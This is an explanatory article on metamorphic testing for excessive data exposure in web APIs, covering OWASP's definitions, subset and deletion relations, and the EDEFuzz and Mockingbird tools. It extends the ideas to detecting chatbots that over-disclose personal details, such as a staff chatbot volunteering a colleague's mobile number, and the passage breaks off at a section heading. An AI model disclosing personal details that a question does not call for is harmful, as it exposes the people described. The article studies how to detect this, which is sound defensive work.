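# Metamorphic testing for over-disclosure of personal data by chatbots

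## Background: excessive data in responses and testing without a known correct answer

Metamorphic testing finds faults in software by comparing two or more related runs of a program, instead of checking a single output against a known correct answer. Testers use it on web APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data from another over the internet, and it can expose an API that returns more data than it should. It is less clear whether the same kind of comparison would work on chatbots, which sometimes give out information about people that the user didn't ask for.

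A web API and a chatbot can both return more personal data than a request calls for. Suppose a company keeps a staff directory on its internal website. To display Maria Keller's job title on her page, the browser sends a request to the directory's API, which returns a record containing her job title and mobile number. The page never displays the number, but anyone who inspects the raw reply can read it. Now suppose the company adds a chatbot with access to the same directory. When a colleague asks for Keller's job title, the chatbot answers that she is head of purchasing and adds her mobile number.

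The mobile number is a personal detail, which is one piece of information about an identifiable person, such as an age or an employer. The chatbot's answer is an over-disclosure because it gives a personal detail that the question did not call for. The API's reply is an example of what security specialists call excessive data exposure, in which a web API returns more data than its client legitimately needs. The client is the program that sent the request, which here is the web page.

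A tester can judge roughly what data the client needs by comparing what the server sent with what the page displays. A chatbot's reader sees the whole answer, including any excess, so the tester can only compare the answer with the question, which is a much less precise guide to what is needed than a page layout.

### What counts as excessive

The usual reference for the API fault is OWASP, the Open Web Application Security Project, a largely volunteer community that publishes free guidance on software security. Its first list of the ten main API risks, which reached a stable version in December 2019, had excessive data exposure in third place, under the label API3:2019. The fault begins, on that account, with developers who "expose all object properties without considering their individual sensitivity" and rely on the client to filter the data before displaying it. (An object here is a record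 in the server's software, and its properties are the fields of that record.)

The full entry, in OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical API Security Risks* (2019), describes a vulnerable API as one that returns sensitive data to the client "by design". In one of the entry's examples, a mobile app displays comments under articles. To send a comment's details, the server runs a general-purpose routine that converts the commenter's whole user record into text, so the response also includes the commenter's personal information. An attacker can get this information without breaking in, just by watching the traffic, so OWASP gave the fault its highest score for ease of exploitation.

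In the next edition, OWASP (2023) merged the category with mass assignment, which is roughly the reverse fault: a client can write to fields that it should not be able to change. The merged category, API3:2023 *Broken Object Property Level Authorization*, is named after what OWASP took to be the root cause of both faults, a missing or faulty permission check on individual fields. Under this entry, an API is vulnerable if it exposes properties that are "considered sensitive and should not be read by the user".

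The 2023 wording changes the criterion as well as the name, because it is based on who has permission to read a field. *Advancing Practical Automated Security Testing for Web Applications* (Pan, 2025) uses a definition from the 2019 list that is based on need: an API is at fault if it exposes meaningfully more than the client legitimately needs. In the staff directory, every employee may be entitled to look up Keller's number, so no permission check has failed, but the page that displays her job title doesn't need the number. Over-disclosure by a chatbot also depends on need, so a test for it can flag an answer that breaks no access rule. The test can also miss a serious leak, since a detail that the question calls for will pass even when the person asking has no right to it.

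### Why scanners miss it

Most automatic testing tools look for signs of failure, such as a crash or an error message. Excessive data exposure produces neither. The server reports success and the page looks right, even though the reply contains extra fields. OWASP concluded in 2019 that automatic tools usually cannot detect the fault, because telling legitimate data from excess requires "a deep understanding of the application".

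Some scanners search the field names in a reply for suspicious words such as "key", "token" or "password" and report the matches, so they miss excessive fields with innocent names. Pan found several retailers whose websites displayed only whether an item was in stock, low or sold out, while their servers sent the exact number of units. Burp Suite, a popular security scanner, failed to flag this at one of them. That retailer maintained that its exact stock levels were not sensitive, so the people who run a system may disagree with a tester about what counts as a leak.

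A better word list would not help much. In another of Pan's cases, an Australian delivery service sent each customer a link to a tracking page, which gave the driver's name and photograph, an estimated time of arrival and the parcel's place in the queue. The page displayed the driver's exact position only once the customer's own parcel was next, but the server sent it every time, along with the driver's speed and the email address and phone number of the driver's manager. A customer who recorded the server's replies could have worked out the route and perhaps the addresses of other customers. The company has since fixed the fault. The driver's location is legitimate once the customer's parcel is next and excessive before then, but the field has the same name in both cases, so no list of names can separate them.

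Testers can find such faults by hand. OWASP's *Testing for Excessive Data Exposure* (2026) describes how a tester can open a page that displays data about a user, record the traffic behind it with the browser's developer tools or an intercepting proxy, and compare the fields on the screen with those in the reply. In the guide's example, a profile page displays a name and an email address, but the reply also contains a scrambled form of the password, a social security number and the network address of the last login. The method is sound but slow, because the tester has to repeat it for each kind of request and for users with different privileges, and has to check nested records, such as an order that includes the customer's date of birth. The tester must also decide at every step what data the client needs, a judgment that an automatic tool cannot make.

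### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

Software testers call the general form of this difficulty the oracle problem. An oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's output is correct, and the problem is the difficulty of deciding this when the right output is not known. Segura, Parejo and colleagues, in *Metamorphic Testing of RESTful Web APIs*, give the example of a search on the music service Spotify for albums with the word "redhouse", which reports 21 matches. To check that number, a tester would have to know every album in the catalogue that fits the search, which is hard for 21 results and infeasible for millions.

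Pan lists several substitutes for a true oracle, but most work poorly for detecting excessive data. A tester can compare a program with an earlier version, but if the staff directory has sent out mobile numbers since its first release, the old and new replies will match and the tester will miss the problem. A tester can also compare two independent implementations of the same service, but a company rarely builds two for its directory. Human inspection works, but has the drawback already described.

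Metamorphic testing gets around the problem by giving up on the correctness of any single output. Segura and colleagues credit the idea to Chen and colleagues, who introduced it in 1998 as a way of reusing existing test cases. Their own illustration is a program that returns the smaller of two whole numbers. Whatever the numbers are, their order should make no difference:

min(a, b) = min(b, a)

This is a metamorphic relation, a property that should hold between the outputs of two or more related runs. The first pair, (a, b), is the source input, and the altered pair, (b, a), is the follow-up input. To apply the relation, a tester runs the program on actual values, such as (2, 3) and then (3, 2), and checks that the two results are equal, without needing to know that the correct answer is 2. A faulty program that always returned the first number would give 2 and then 3, and the mismatch would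 reveal the fault.

In general terms, let f be the function that the program should compute, x₀ the source input and x₁, …, xₙ the follow-up inputs, with n at least 1. A metamorphic relation is then a relation

R(x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₀), f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

that holds whenever f is the intended function. It has a part that concerns the inputs (the second pair is the first one reversed) and a part that concerns the outputs (the results are equal). The first part tells the tester how to build the follow-up input from the source input, so a single relation can generate as many tests as there are starting values. When the inputs are requests to an API or questions to a chatbot, the corresponding terms are source query and follow-up query.

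The same method works for the Spotify search. The number of matches should not depend on how many results the service puts on a page. When the testers repeated the "redhouse" search and raised the page size from 20 to 50, the total went from 21 to 27. At least one total had to be wrong, and the testers could tell this without knowing the correct number of albums. Spotify's developers traced the fault to an earlier repair with unintended side effects.

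Passing a metamorphic test is only weak evidence that a program is correct, a limitation that will matter for chatbots. If a program meant to return the smaller of two numbers returned the larger instead, it would still satisfy min(a, b) = min(b, a) every time, because the order of the inputs would not affect its output, but it would be wrong for every pair of unequal numbers. A failure is much stronger evidence of a fault, but only if every correct program must satisfy the relation. This is clear for the minimum of two numbers, but for most software, finding suitable relations takes knowledge of the program and some ingenuity. A tester who picks a relation that correct programs can break will report faults that do not exist.

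Two metamorphic relations apply directly to excessive data. Under the subset relation, a wider request should return everything that a narrower one does. Under the deletion relation, which Pan's tool EDEFuzz applies, a field is unneeded if removing it from the reply leaves the page unchanged. A similar chatbot test would ask a question about a person, then a narrower one, and check that the second answer contains correspondingly fewer personal details.

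### Where a chatbot's personal details come from

The APIs described above typically take their data from a database whose contents the developer can list. A chatbot may draw on several sources in one answer, and a tester can control some of them much more than others.

| Source | How a personal detail gets into the answer | What a tester can control |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The language model absorbed the detail from text during training and reproduces it without looking anything up | Almost nothing, unless the tester also trains the model |
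| Web search | The chatbot runs a search and draws on the pages it finds | Whether search is on, in many products; the results only if the tester can substitute saved pages |
| Stored memory or a profile | The service keeps notes from earlier conversations, or account data, and adds them to the model's input | Most of it, on a test account whose memory the tester can fill and erase |
| Documents | A user uploads a file, or the operator's software retrieves passages from a collection | All of it, if the tester writes the documents |
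| Tools | The chatbot calls another program, such as a calendar or a staff directory, and receives its reply | All of it, if the tester replaces the program with a stand-in that returns a fixed record |

Testers need to control the data available to the chatbot because comparing two runs is informative only if both had access to the same data. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot with live web search for a politician's career history, and then for the politician's current post alone. If only the second search returns a page containing a home address, the narrower answer may include a detail that the wider one lacked. The difference may come from the search results rather than from how the chatbot treats narrow questions.

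In the cleanest setup, the tester invents a person and puts a record of, say, ten details into a document or a stand-in tool. The tester then knows everything there is to disclose. If search is off, the chatbot's memory is empty and the name is unusual enough not to match a real person, any detail in the answer that is not in the record must be an inference or a fabrication. However, this setup provides no evidence about disclosures concerning real people. A chatbot that discloses only what is needed from an invented record may still reveal details it learned in training about a local official.

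The API fault and the chatbot fault can occur together when a chatbot uses tools. If the chatbot requests Keller's job title and the staff directory returns her entire record, her mobile number is in the model's input before the model starts its answer. The excess data then came from the directory, even if the chatbot's answer is where the colleague first sees it.

Over-disclosure in this sense is distinct from the deliberate extraction of training data, which has its own research literature. In an extraction attack, someone tries to make a model reproduce text that it memorized in training, often with unnatural prompts and many attempts, and the attack succeeds if the private text appears at all. The colleague who asks about Keller wants a job title and is not trying to bypass any protection. Defences against extraction do not rule out over-disclosure in ordinary use, because a model that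 had memorized nothing about anyone could still return a whole directory record to a person who asked for one line of it.

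## Comparing API responses to wider and narrower requests

The subset relation is one of six patterns that Segura and colleagues defined for web APIs. Each pattern describes how responses to related requests should compare, and the tester chooses the requests to suit the API. The examples below come from Spotify and YouTube.

| Pattern | What should hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The responses contain the same items, in any order. | Sorting a video search by date or by rating returns the same videos. |
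| Equality | The responses contain the same items in the same order. | Naming the default sort order gives the same list as naming none. |
| Subset | Each narrower response contains only items from the wider one before it. | Searching a smaller area adds no videos. |
| Disjoint | The responses have no items in common. | A search for 2D videos and a search for 3D videos do not overlap. |
| Complete | The follow-up responses together contain exactly the items of the source response. | Short, medium and long videos add up to the unrestricted results. |
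| Difference | The responses differ only in a known set of properties. | Uploading a shorter video with a new description changes the description, duration and size on record, and nothing else. |

For the Subset pattern, let S be the set of items returned for the source query, and F₁, F₂, …, Fₙ the sets returned for narrower and narrower follow-up queries. Then

S ⊇ F₁ ⊇ F₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Fₙ

where ⊇ means "contains every member of". In the authors' example, the source query asks YouTube for videos with the keyword "marathon" from within 50 km of New York. The follow-up queries reduce the distance to 20 km and then to 5 km. Any place within 5 km of the city is also within 20 km and 50 km, so a video that appears in a narrower list but not in a wider one reveals a fault. Any filter can supply such a test, and YouTube's search offered more than 20 of them.

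One of the violations was obvious from the totals. A Spotify search for albums matching "banana boat" returned 35 results, and restricting it to albums playable in Spain raised the number to 45. Testers also have to compare the items themselves, because a narrower search can return fewer results and still include some that the wider search did not. A YouTube search for "equilibrise" returned 49 videos, and the same search limited to videos under four minutes returned 40, eight of which were missing from the longer list.

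A violation does not show which response is wrong. Those eight videos may have been missing from the wide response, or they may not have belonged in the narrow one. On YouTube the usual cause was missing results, so a violation is not always a sign of excess data. The relation can also hold when both responses are wrong. One YouTube search limited to 100 km around New York returned a video from 212 km away. If the service had doubled every distance, the 5 km results would still have been among the 20 km results, and the 20 km results among the 50 km results.

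### How many faults the patterns found

Segura and colleagues first tried the patterns on four student-built APIs. They wrote 33 relations for these APIs, 15 of the Subset type. A tool then made small changes to the source code, such as replacing a multiplication with a division, to produce faulty versions. The tests detected 302 of 317 such faults, or 95.3%.

The trial on commercial services used 20 relations for Spotify and 40 for YouTube, and 16 of these 60 were Subset relations. Across 4,720 tests, the two services violated 21 relations, including six Subset relations. The violations came from 11 separate issues, 10 of which the services' developers or other users confirmed or reproduced. This is good evidence that the patterns find real faults in mature products. It is not strong evidence about privacy, since none of the 11 issues involved personal data. On average, only 4.8% of Subset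 tests failed at Spotify and 1.7% at YouTube, so a tester who tried a single pair of requests would probably have found nothing.

Testing live services posed two difficulties. First, their data changes constantly, so a video uploaded between the source query and the follow-up query could produce a violation even if the service had no fault. The researchers therefore reran every failed test and recorded the violation only if it happened again, although this rule also discards real faults that occur only some of the time. Second, a service may omit items from a very large result set to respond faster, so the researchers kept only tests whose responses contained between 1 and 50 items, with a higher limit for three relations. With this restriction, they discarded 464,309 of the 469,029 tests they generated, and the whole process took about 286 hours. Developers who test their own API and know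 how it shortens results could relax the limit.

Segura and colleagues wrote their relations by hand after reading each service's documentation. *Multi-Agent LLM-based Metamorphic Testing for REST APIs* (Khan, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes ARMeta, a tool that uses language models to derive relations from an API's machine-readable specification. One model proposes relations, including some based on filters, another drops those that the specification does not support, and others turn the rest into runnable tests. This automation reduces the labour, but someone still has to decide what counts as a narrower request, and there are at least three ways to narrow one.

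### Fewer records

A filter reduces the number of records in the response. Suppose a program asks the staff directory for everyone in purchasing. The directory replies in JSON, a common text format that lists each field's name and value:

```json
[
  {"id": 7, "name": "Maria Keller", "mobile": "555-0142"},
  {"id": 12, "name": "Tom Brandt", "mobile": "555-0178"}
]
```

The follow-up query asks only for purchasing staff in the Hamburg office:

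```json
[
  {"id": 7, "name": "Maria Keller", "mobile": "555-0142"}
]
```

The tester compares the identifiers in the two responses. Record 7 is in both, so the relation holds. A record 31 that appeared only in the second response would have violated it. The mobile numbers don't affect the result. If the page displays only names, those numbers are excess data in both responses, but the test still passes because a filter changes which people appear, not what the API returns about each of them.

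### Fewer fields

Some APIs let the client list the fields it wants. JSON:API's *Latest Specification (v1.1)*, a published convention for APIs that exchange JSON, calls this feature sparse fieldsets. In one of JSON:API's *Examples*, a client requests an article together with its author, and the author's record looks like this:

```json
{"type": "people", "id": "42",
 "attributes": {"name": "John", "age": 80, "gender": "male"}}
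```

When the client adds `fields[people]=name` to the request, the record shrinks:

```json
{"type": "people", "id": "42",
 "attributes": {"name": "John"}}
```

The sets here contain field names, and the subset relation holds because the wider response already included the name. Both responses include the type and identifier because these identify the record, so the test should leave them out of the comparison.

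Under the specification, a server must not add fields that the client did not list. The tester can therefore check a single response against the fields listed in the request, which is better than relying on a relation between two runs. The same is true of GraphQL, a query language in which every request lists the fields to return. According to GraphQL's *Current Working Draft*, a client "will receive exactly that information and nothing more". Neither rule prevents a careless developer from listing fields that the page never uses.

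Testers have also varied which fields a query requests. *White-Box and Black-Box Fuzzing for GraphQL APIs* (2022) describes deviation testing, an earlier technique by Vargas and colleagues that creates new tests by adding fields to an existing query or deleting them.

To avoid false alarms, the tester should list the fields in both requests and make sure that the longer list contains the shorter, because a request that lists no fields may not return all of them. JSON:API allows the server to answer such a request with all fields, some of them or none. In Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's API for user accounts and other cloud data, a request for a user returns 11 properties by default, including the job title and mobile number. The department is not among them, but a client can ask for it with the `$select` parameter. A request for the department alone then returns a field that the supposedly wider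 response lacked, and the relation fails although the API is working as documented. A developer in the forum thread *Must I return all resource object attributes without a sparse fieldset specified?* describes building the same behaviour on purpose, with "on-demand" fields that the server sends only when a client names them.

### Fewer rights

A tester can also send the same request twice and change only the permissions behind it. In January 2024 Microsoft gave apps that run without a signed-in user access to a restricted permission, which lets them read only basic properties of user accounts. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Graph User.ReadBasic.All Application Permission Available* (2024) compares the results of one query under the full and the restricted permission. Four of the fields, written as JSON, came back like this under the full permission:

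```json
{"surname": "Doyle", "jobTitle": "Chief Police Sleuth",
 "mobilePhone": "1 405 1461511", "city": "NYC"}
```

Under the restricted permission, three of the four were blank:

```json
{"surname": "Doyle", "jobTitle": null,
 "mobilePhone": null, "city": null}
```

Both responses have the same field names, so a test that compared only names would find no difference. The tester has to treat an empty field as absent.

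A response can reveal personal data even when the restricted fields are correctly blanked. Office 365 for IT Pros reports that Microsoft also fixed a bug that had let apps filter on properties they should not have been able to use, such as an employee's hire date. An app could in principle have tried one date after another until a given employee appeared in the results. It would then have learned the hire date, even though every response would have passed the subset test.

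*Metamorphic Security Testing for Web Systems* (Mai, Pastore and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to compare user rights across a whole website. A program called a crawler logs in as each user and records the links the site offers them. The software then looks for a page that the site offers to user A but not to user B, replays A's requests with B's login, and compares the results. If B receives the same page as A, the site has probably failed to check B's rights.

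To limit false alarms, the software skips the comparison if B is A's supervisor, who may be entitled to see everything A sees. It also skips requests that gave A an error message, because B might correctly get the same message.

Mai and colleagues wrote 22 relations of this general kind and tested a commercial healthcare system and Jenkins, a widely used program for automating software builds. They detected 10 of the 12 known vulnerabilities that the relations were meant to catch. Jenkins had 20 known vulnerabilities that an attacker could trigger from its web pages, and the relations addressed eight of them. False alarms came from 32 of 6,401 follow-up inputs, about 0.5%, because the crawler had missed some links that users could legitimately follow. A later version of the work, *Metamorphic Testing for Web System Security* (Chaleshtari, Pastore and colleagues, 2022), expanded the catalogue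 to 76 relations. These detected 85% of the targeted vulnerabilities in Jenkins and Joomla, a program for managing website content, with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.19%. They also revealed a previously unreported vulnerability in Jenkins.

The requirement that two users receive different pages suits faults in which a site returns a page it should have refused, but it is too weak to detect excess fields. If the staff directory removed Keller's salary from B's copy of her record but left her home address, the two responses would differ and the test would pass. The subset relation would also miss the address, because B's copy contains nothing that A's lacks. The tester would need a list of the fields that B may see.

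The subset relation also assumes that one user's access rights include the other's, which is not always true. For example, a personnel officer may be allowed to see salaries but not laptop serial numbers, and a technician the reverse. Neither user's response should then be a subset of the other's, so a test that expects a subset would report a fault in a correct system.

### An API that returns everything

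The subset relation misses an important case of excess data. An API that ignores the narrowing and returns the same full response each time still satisfies the relation, however the tester narrows the request, because every set is a subset of itself.

An API that ignores a request for fewer fields can still pass a subset test, because the source query and the follow-up query return the same properties. A developer posting as Some Guy (2024) reported this behaviour in *$select query not working on a call to /me*. Microsoft Graph ignored the `$select` parameter for a personal account and returned all 11 default properties, even when the request was for the display name alone. The post had no reply, so the cause is uncertain.

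Segura and colleagues failed to detect 15 of the faults seeded in the student APIs. Seven of these made an API return either nothing or everything, whatever the request. The other eight affected randomly generated identifiers in the same way in both runs, so no comparison could expose them. Segura and colleagues consider the seven unimportant because any sensible manual test would find them. That is reasonable for a search, where a user would soon notice that a filter does nothing. It is less convincing for excess fields, because the web page hides them and a tester sees only the job title.

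The strict subset relation, written S ⊋ F, fixes part of the problem by requiring the wider response to contain everything in the narrower one and at least one more item. Segura and colleagues added it after the ordinary subset relation had missed some seeded faults. An API that always returns everything fails the strict version because its two responses are equal, and one that always returns nothing fails for the same reason.

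The strict relation causes false alarms whenever narrowing the request should remove nothing. If every marathon video within 50 km of New York was filmed within 20 km, the two lists should be identical. The same is true if everyone in purchasing works in Hamburg, or if the narrower request drops only Keller's mobile number and none is on record. A tester who controls the data can prevent this by adding a record that the wider request should return and the narrower one should not, such as a buyer based in Munich. On someone else's live service, the tester has to look for a source query whose response already includes an item that the filter should remove.

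The Disjoint pattern avoids this risk and still catches an API that returns everything. The results of a search for 2D videos and a search for 3D videos should never overlap. If the service ignores the filter, they will overlap even if it has only one video to return. The pattern also works for fields. The responses to a request for John's name and a request for his age should share only the identifier and type of his record.

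Strictness is also easily satisfied. Suppose a client asks for John's name alone and the server drops his age but leaves his gender:

```json
{"type": "people", "id": "42",
 "attributes": {"name": "John", "gender": "male"}}
```

The response is smaller than the full record, so the strict relation holds even though the server sent a field that the client did not request. Checking the response against the list of requested fields would catch the error. This check is impossible when a request lists no fields, which supports the claim that relations between requests cannot detect excessive data exposure.

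## Finding unneeded API fields by deleting them from the response

EDEFuzz alters the server's response rather than the request. It deletes one field from the response, loads the web page with the remaining data, and compares the result with the original page. If the two pages are identical, the page did not need the field. Pan, Cohney and colleagues (2024) introduced EDEFuzz as the first tool to search web applications systematically for excessive data exposure, and Pan describes it more fully in the 2025 thesis.

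The comparison uses the DOM (Document Object Model), the tree of elements, attributes and text that a browser builds in order to display a page. Let R be the response, d one of its fields, and D(R) the tree that the browser builds from R. The field d is unneeded if

D(R without d) = D(R)

Under the deletion relation, a field is excess data if deleting it from the API response doesn't change the page. In the staff directory, Keller's mobile number is excess because her page would look the same without it. Deleting her job title would leave a gap, so the page needs that field.

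The test reveals a fault when deleting a field leaves the page unchanged, because if the server sent only what the page needs, every deletion would change the page. In most metamorphic tests, a mismatch between two outputs reveals the fault instead. The tester does not have to list the needed fields in advance, because the page serves as the oracle.

### Recording and replaying a page

Segura and colleagues had to rerun failed tests because the data behind a live service keeps changing. EDEFuzz avoids this by recording a page once and running every test on the recording.

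The tester chooses the API request to examine, opens the page and does whatever triggers that request. For a shop's stock check, this might mean typing a postcode and clicking a button. A proxy, a program that sits between the browser and the server, saves all the requests and responses. A browser extension records the tester's steps. The recording ends with an instruction to wait until the stock information appears, so that the tool does not compare half-loaded pages.

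In the replay phase, the browser repeats those steps, but its requests go to a simulated server on the tester's computer. This server returns the recorded response to every request except the one under test, for which it returns a copy with one field missing. The real site receives no test traffic, and the recorded data stays the same between runs. The method also works for pages behind a login, because the recording contains the responses the logged-in user received.

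The Australian delivery service's tracking page shows how the deletions work. This is a much shortened version of the server's response, with invented values:

```json
{"driver": {"full_name": "Sam Hill",
            "location": {"speed": 7.6,
                         "location": "-37.80,144.99"}},
 "manager": {"phone": "555-0163"}}
```

EDEFuzz treats the response as a tree and deletes only its leaves, the single values at the ends of the branches. This response has four leaves, so the tool runs four tests. While other customers are ahead in the queue, the page displays the driver's name but not the position, the speed or the manager's phone number. The tool flags these last three values because deleting any of them leaves the page unchanged, whereas deleting the name changes it.

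If the tester made a second recording when the parcel was next in line, deleting the position would change the page, so the tool would not flag the position. The verdict would then depend on the situation, as it should. The page requests fresh data at regular intervals, so needing the position later does not justify sending it early. Burp Suite, which relies on suspicious names and patterns, found only the email addresses in the real response.

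### Comparing the pages and reviewing the results

Two loads of a page can differ even when the server sends the same data, for example because the page displays the time or inserts advertisements at random. EDEFuzz therefore replays the unaltered response a few times before deleting anything. If only some text or attribute values vary, it ignores those places in later comparisons. If elements appear or disappear, it stops, because it could not separate the effect of a deletion from the page's own variation. The tester can also limit the comparison to one part of the page, such as the panel with the driver's details.

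When deleting a field causes an error, the tool does not flag that field. This cautious approach can miss excess data. For example, if the page's code reads a phone number that it never displays, and stops working without it, the tool will treat the number as needed.

A reviewer then explores the page to see whether it uses the flagged fields after further clicks, and judges whether each field is sensitive. Under Pan's rule, a field is sensitive if a person can interpret its value, perhaps after simple decoding, and the user could not legitimately have obtained the information in another way.

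Most of the work is automatic but can be slow. Preparing a site and judging the sensitivity of its flagged fields each took at most 20 minutes. The tool ran about eight tests a minute, and the largest response in the main experiment, with 4,249 fields, took more than 12 hours.

Pan also measured how much the tool helped 20 students with a background in security or software testing. They took an average of 5.7 minutes to identify the unneeded fields in a small web application when they had the tool's output, and 7.9 minutes in another application when they didn't. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), and four participants were slower with the tool. Some repeated the whole check by hand even with the output, which probably reduced the measured benefit.

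### Unneeded fields and sensitive fields

To measure accuracy, Pan used eight Australian websites that the researchers knew well enough to judge what each page did with its data.

| What the page was loading | Fields in the response | Flagged | Confirmed unused | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking history of a parcel | 189 | 124 | 124 | 0 |
| Members of a student group | 18 | 16 | 14 | 2 |
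| Stock at a first retailer | 2,600 | 2,580 | 2,504 | 104 |
| Stock at a second retailer | 545 | 506 | 479 | 9 |
| Stock at a third retailer | 4,249 | 4,147 | 4,127 | 0 |
| Stock at a fourth retailer | 120 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Flight prices for 30 days | 778 | 749 | 749 | 0 |
| Vehicles for sale | 1,465 | 1,066 | 1,066 | 19 |
| Total | 9,964 | 9,288 | 9,163 | 134 |

Of the 9,288 flagged fields, 9,163 (98.65%) were truly unused. The other 125 were false alarms because the page used them only after further interaction, such as in a window that opened when the user clicked something.

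At least 92% of all the fields were unused, so a tool that flagged every field without testing any would have been right at least 92% of the time, which makes the 98.65% less impressive. The total also depends heavily on a few large responses full of repeated structures, and the third retailer alone supplied almost half of the flagged fields. The percentage covers only the fields that the tool flagged, so it doesn't show how many unused fields the tool missed.

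Only 134 of the unused fields, about 1.5%, were sensitive. Sensitivity depends on what a field contains and who is entitled to know it, not on whether the page uses it. EDEFuzz will therefore not flag a sensitive field that a page displays but should have withheld, because deleting the field changes the page.

Most of the sensitive fields did not concern people either. Stock checks accounted for 113 of them and the vehicle site for another 19. The remaining two came from a learning management system. Its page displayed only the names of the students in a group, but the response also listed every subject in which each student had enrolled, and any student could obtain that response. The experiment is good evidence that deletion finds unused fields, but it contains few cases of leaked personal data. Anyone who tests a chatbot by counting unneeded personal details will also have to separate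 trivial excess from serious leaks.

Pan also tried the tool on 69 sites from Alexa's top 200 websites, and it worked on 53 of them. Non-deterministic behaviour caused 15 of the 16 failures. Nine sites changed their page structure between loads, and six put random tokens into their requests, so the simulated server could not match these to the recording. The last site used a browser feature that the tool did not support.

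Pan and colleagues report 33,365 potential leaks from the trial on popular sites, but after review, only one of the 53 sites was found to expose sensitive data. On that site, the server for a device driver download page also sent the names of employees. Four of the eight Australian sites had exposed sensitive data. Pan suspects that the popular sites did better because more people have tested them. This is plausible, but both samples covered only one API request per site.

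### Fields that matter only together

Deleting one field at a time assumes that each field's effect is independent of the others. Pan checked this on the 53 sites by deleting all the flagged fields at once. On three sites the page changed, although no single deletion had changed it.

A fallback in the page's code could produce this result. Suppose a page displays the field `full_name` if it is present, and otherwise joins `first_name` and `last_name`. Deleting any one of these fields alone leaves the same text on the page, so EDEFuzz would flag all three, but a developer who removed all three would leave the page without a name. Pan leaves open whether such fields are excessive. By the definition of need used here, the server has to send the name in one form, so only the duplicate is excessive.

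Testing every pair of fields would take far longer. The response with 4,249 fields has about nine million pairs, which would take one computer more than two years at eight tests a minute. Deleting all the flagged fields together can quickly show that some of them depend on each other, but not which ones.

### When an unchanged page is misleading

A client can need a field that it never displays, such as an order number that a page takes from one response and sends back in a later request. *Mockingbird* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competing tool that follows each value from the response through the page's code. The tool counts a value as needed if the code displays it, stores it in the browser, sends it in a further request or uses it to determine what runs next.

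Xia and colleagues compared the tools on eight open-source web applications. Five experienced engineers had read each application's code and labelled the fields it needed.

| Measure | EDEFuzz | Mockingbird |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged fields that were unneeded | 68.1% | 83.9% |
| Share of unneeded fields that the tool flagged | 63.2% | 96.0% |

EDEFuzz's false alarms came largely from fields that the application used internally without displaying them. It also missed many unused fields in a music player because the progress bar kept moving during the tests. The page changed whichever field the tool deleted, so the tool treated those fields as needed. A timed promotional pop-up had the same effect in an online shop. Mockingbird was also about 20 times faster than EDEFuzz, because it does not reload the page for every field.

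These results come from the developers of the rival tool, who also built the benchmark. Under their definition, unlike Pan's, a value can count as needed even if it never reaches the screen, which explains part of the difference in false alarms. Xia and colleagues have the stronger case on the missed fields, because a moving progress bar is not evidence that the page needs anything from the API.

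Deletion also cannot test how precise a field has to be. Suppose a page converts an exact stock count into the words "in stock" and displays nothing when the count is missing. Deleting the count would change the page, so EDEFuzz would treat it as needed, even though a yes or no would be enough. This did not happen in Pan's evaluation, but Pan suggests catching such cases by changing the value instead of deleting it. If the page stays the same when the count goes from 40 to 41, it does not need the exact number. Personal details can also be too granular, as when an exact address appears where a city would do.

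### Altering requests or altering responses

Pan says the tool can find excess data because it alters the response. Pan calls the request-based relations of Segura and colleagues "inapplicable to detecting EDE" (excessive data exposure). This is right for record filters, such as the directory search limited to Hamburg, because a filter does not change which fields the API returns.

The claim fails for an API that accepts a list of wanted fields and ignores it. Suppose a client requests John's name, age and gender, and then only his name, but the server returns all three both times. The subset relation holds because the responses are equal. To catch the fault, let C be the set of fields that the narrowing removed from the request, here age and gender, and F the set of fields in the follow-up response. The two sets should have nothing in common:

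F ∩ C = ∅

This is the exclusion relation. The server violates it by returning the age and gender again, and the tester can find this excess data without examining any web page. JSON:API even lets a client send an empty list, which means the server should return no fields for that type of record, so any field it does return is a fault.

"Inapplicable" is too strong, because the tester has detected excess data from the request alone, even though Pan could correctly reply that checking one response against the list is enough, without a second run. OWASP recommends another test of this kind in its guidance on excessive data exposure. The tester requests a user's record as that user, as a different user and without logging in, and checks whether all three responses contain the sensitive fields.

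Tests based on requests cannot find fields that the client asks for but never uses. In *The Tragedy of Convenience*, Danish, Acharya and colleagues (2026) studied links that companies text to customers and identified 177 services whose links gave anyone who had them access to personal data. At 76 of these services, the browser received more personal data than the page displayed. For example, one restaurant ordering page displayed only the delivery address, but the response included contact details and the driver's licence plate number.

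Three of the services used GraphQL, but their pages requested complete user profiles or order details and filtered them in the browser, instead of requesting only the fields they needed. A server that answers such a request correctly satisfies the exclusion relation, which detects servers that return fields the client did not request. The deletion relation would expose the unused fields and so show that the client requested too much.

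### Why deletion does not work on a chatbot's answer

EDEFuzz can delete the driver's speed without touching the driver's name because the response consists of separate fields. Prose mixes details together. If a chatbot writes that Keller took over purchasing after her maternity leave, one clause gives her job, her sex and the fact that she has a child. A tester would have to decide where one detail ends and the next begins, and the words left after a deletion might still imply the deleted detail.

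The method also needs a client that does the same thing whenever it receives the same data. Many web pages behave consistently enough, although random behaviour can easily defeat the test, as the failures on popular sites show. The client for a chatbot's answer is a human reader, and no tester can replay a reader's reaction thousands of times with one detail missing and compare the results.

An even more basic obstacle is that a chatbot's answer is both the response and the display. Deleting any detail from the answer, such as Keller's mobile number, would change the text on the screen. The deletion relation would therefore class every detail as needed, and the test could never find an over-disclosure.

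Testers can still delete data from the records that a tool returns to a chatbot before it answers, because those records have separate fields. For the answer itself, they need another way to judge which details are necessary. *AgentRaft* (2026), a tool that looks for unnecessary data passing between the functions that a language-model agent calls, has several language models vote on whether a field was necessary. In a narrowing test, the tester would instead change which details the question requires and check whether the details in the answer change accordingly.

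## Whether a narrower question should return fewer personal details

A narrowing test needs two questions, one of which asks for less than the other. With an API, the tester can usually check this from the fields and filters in the requests. A question in everyday language doesn't list the data it asks for, and its wording can mislead. Suppose a manager asks the staff chatbot who works in purchasing, and then who in purchasing is on sick leave. The second question is more specific and its answer names fewer people, but it also reveals something about their health, which the first question didn't ask about.

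### What makes one question narrower

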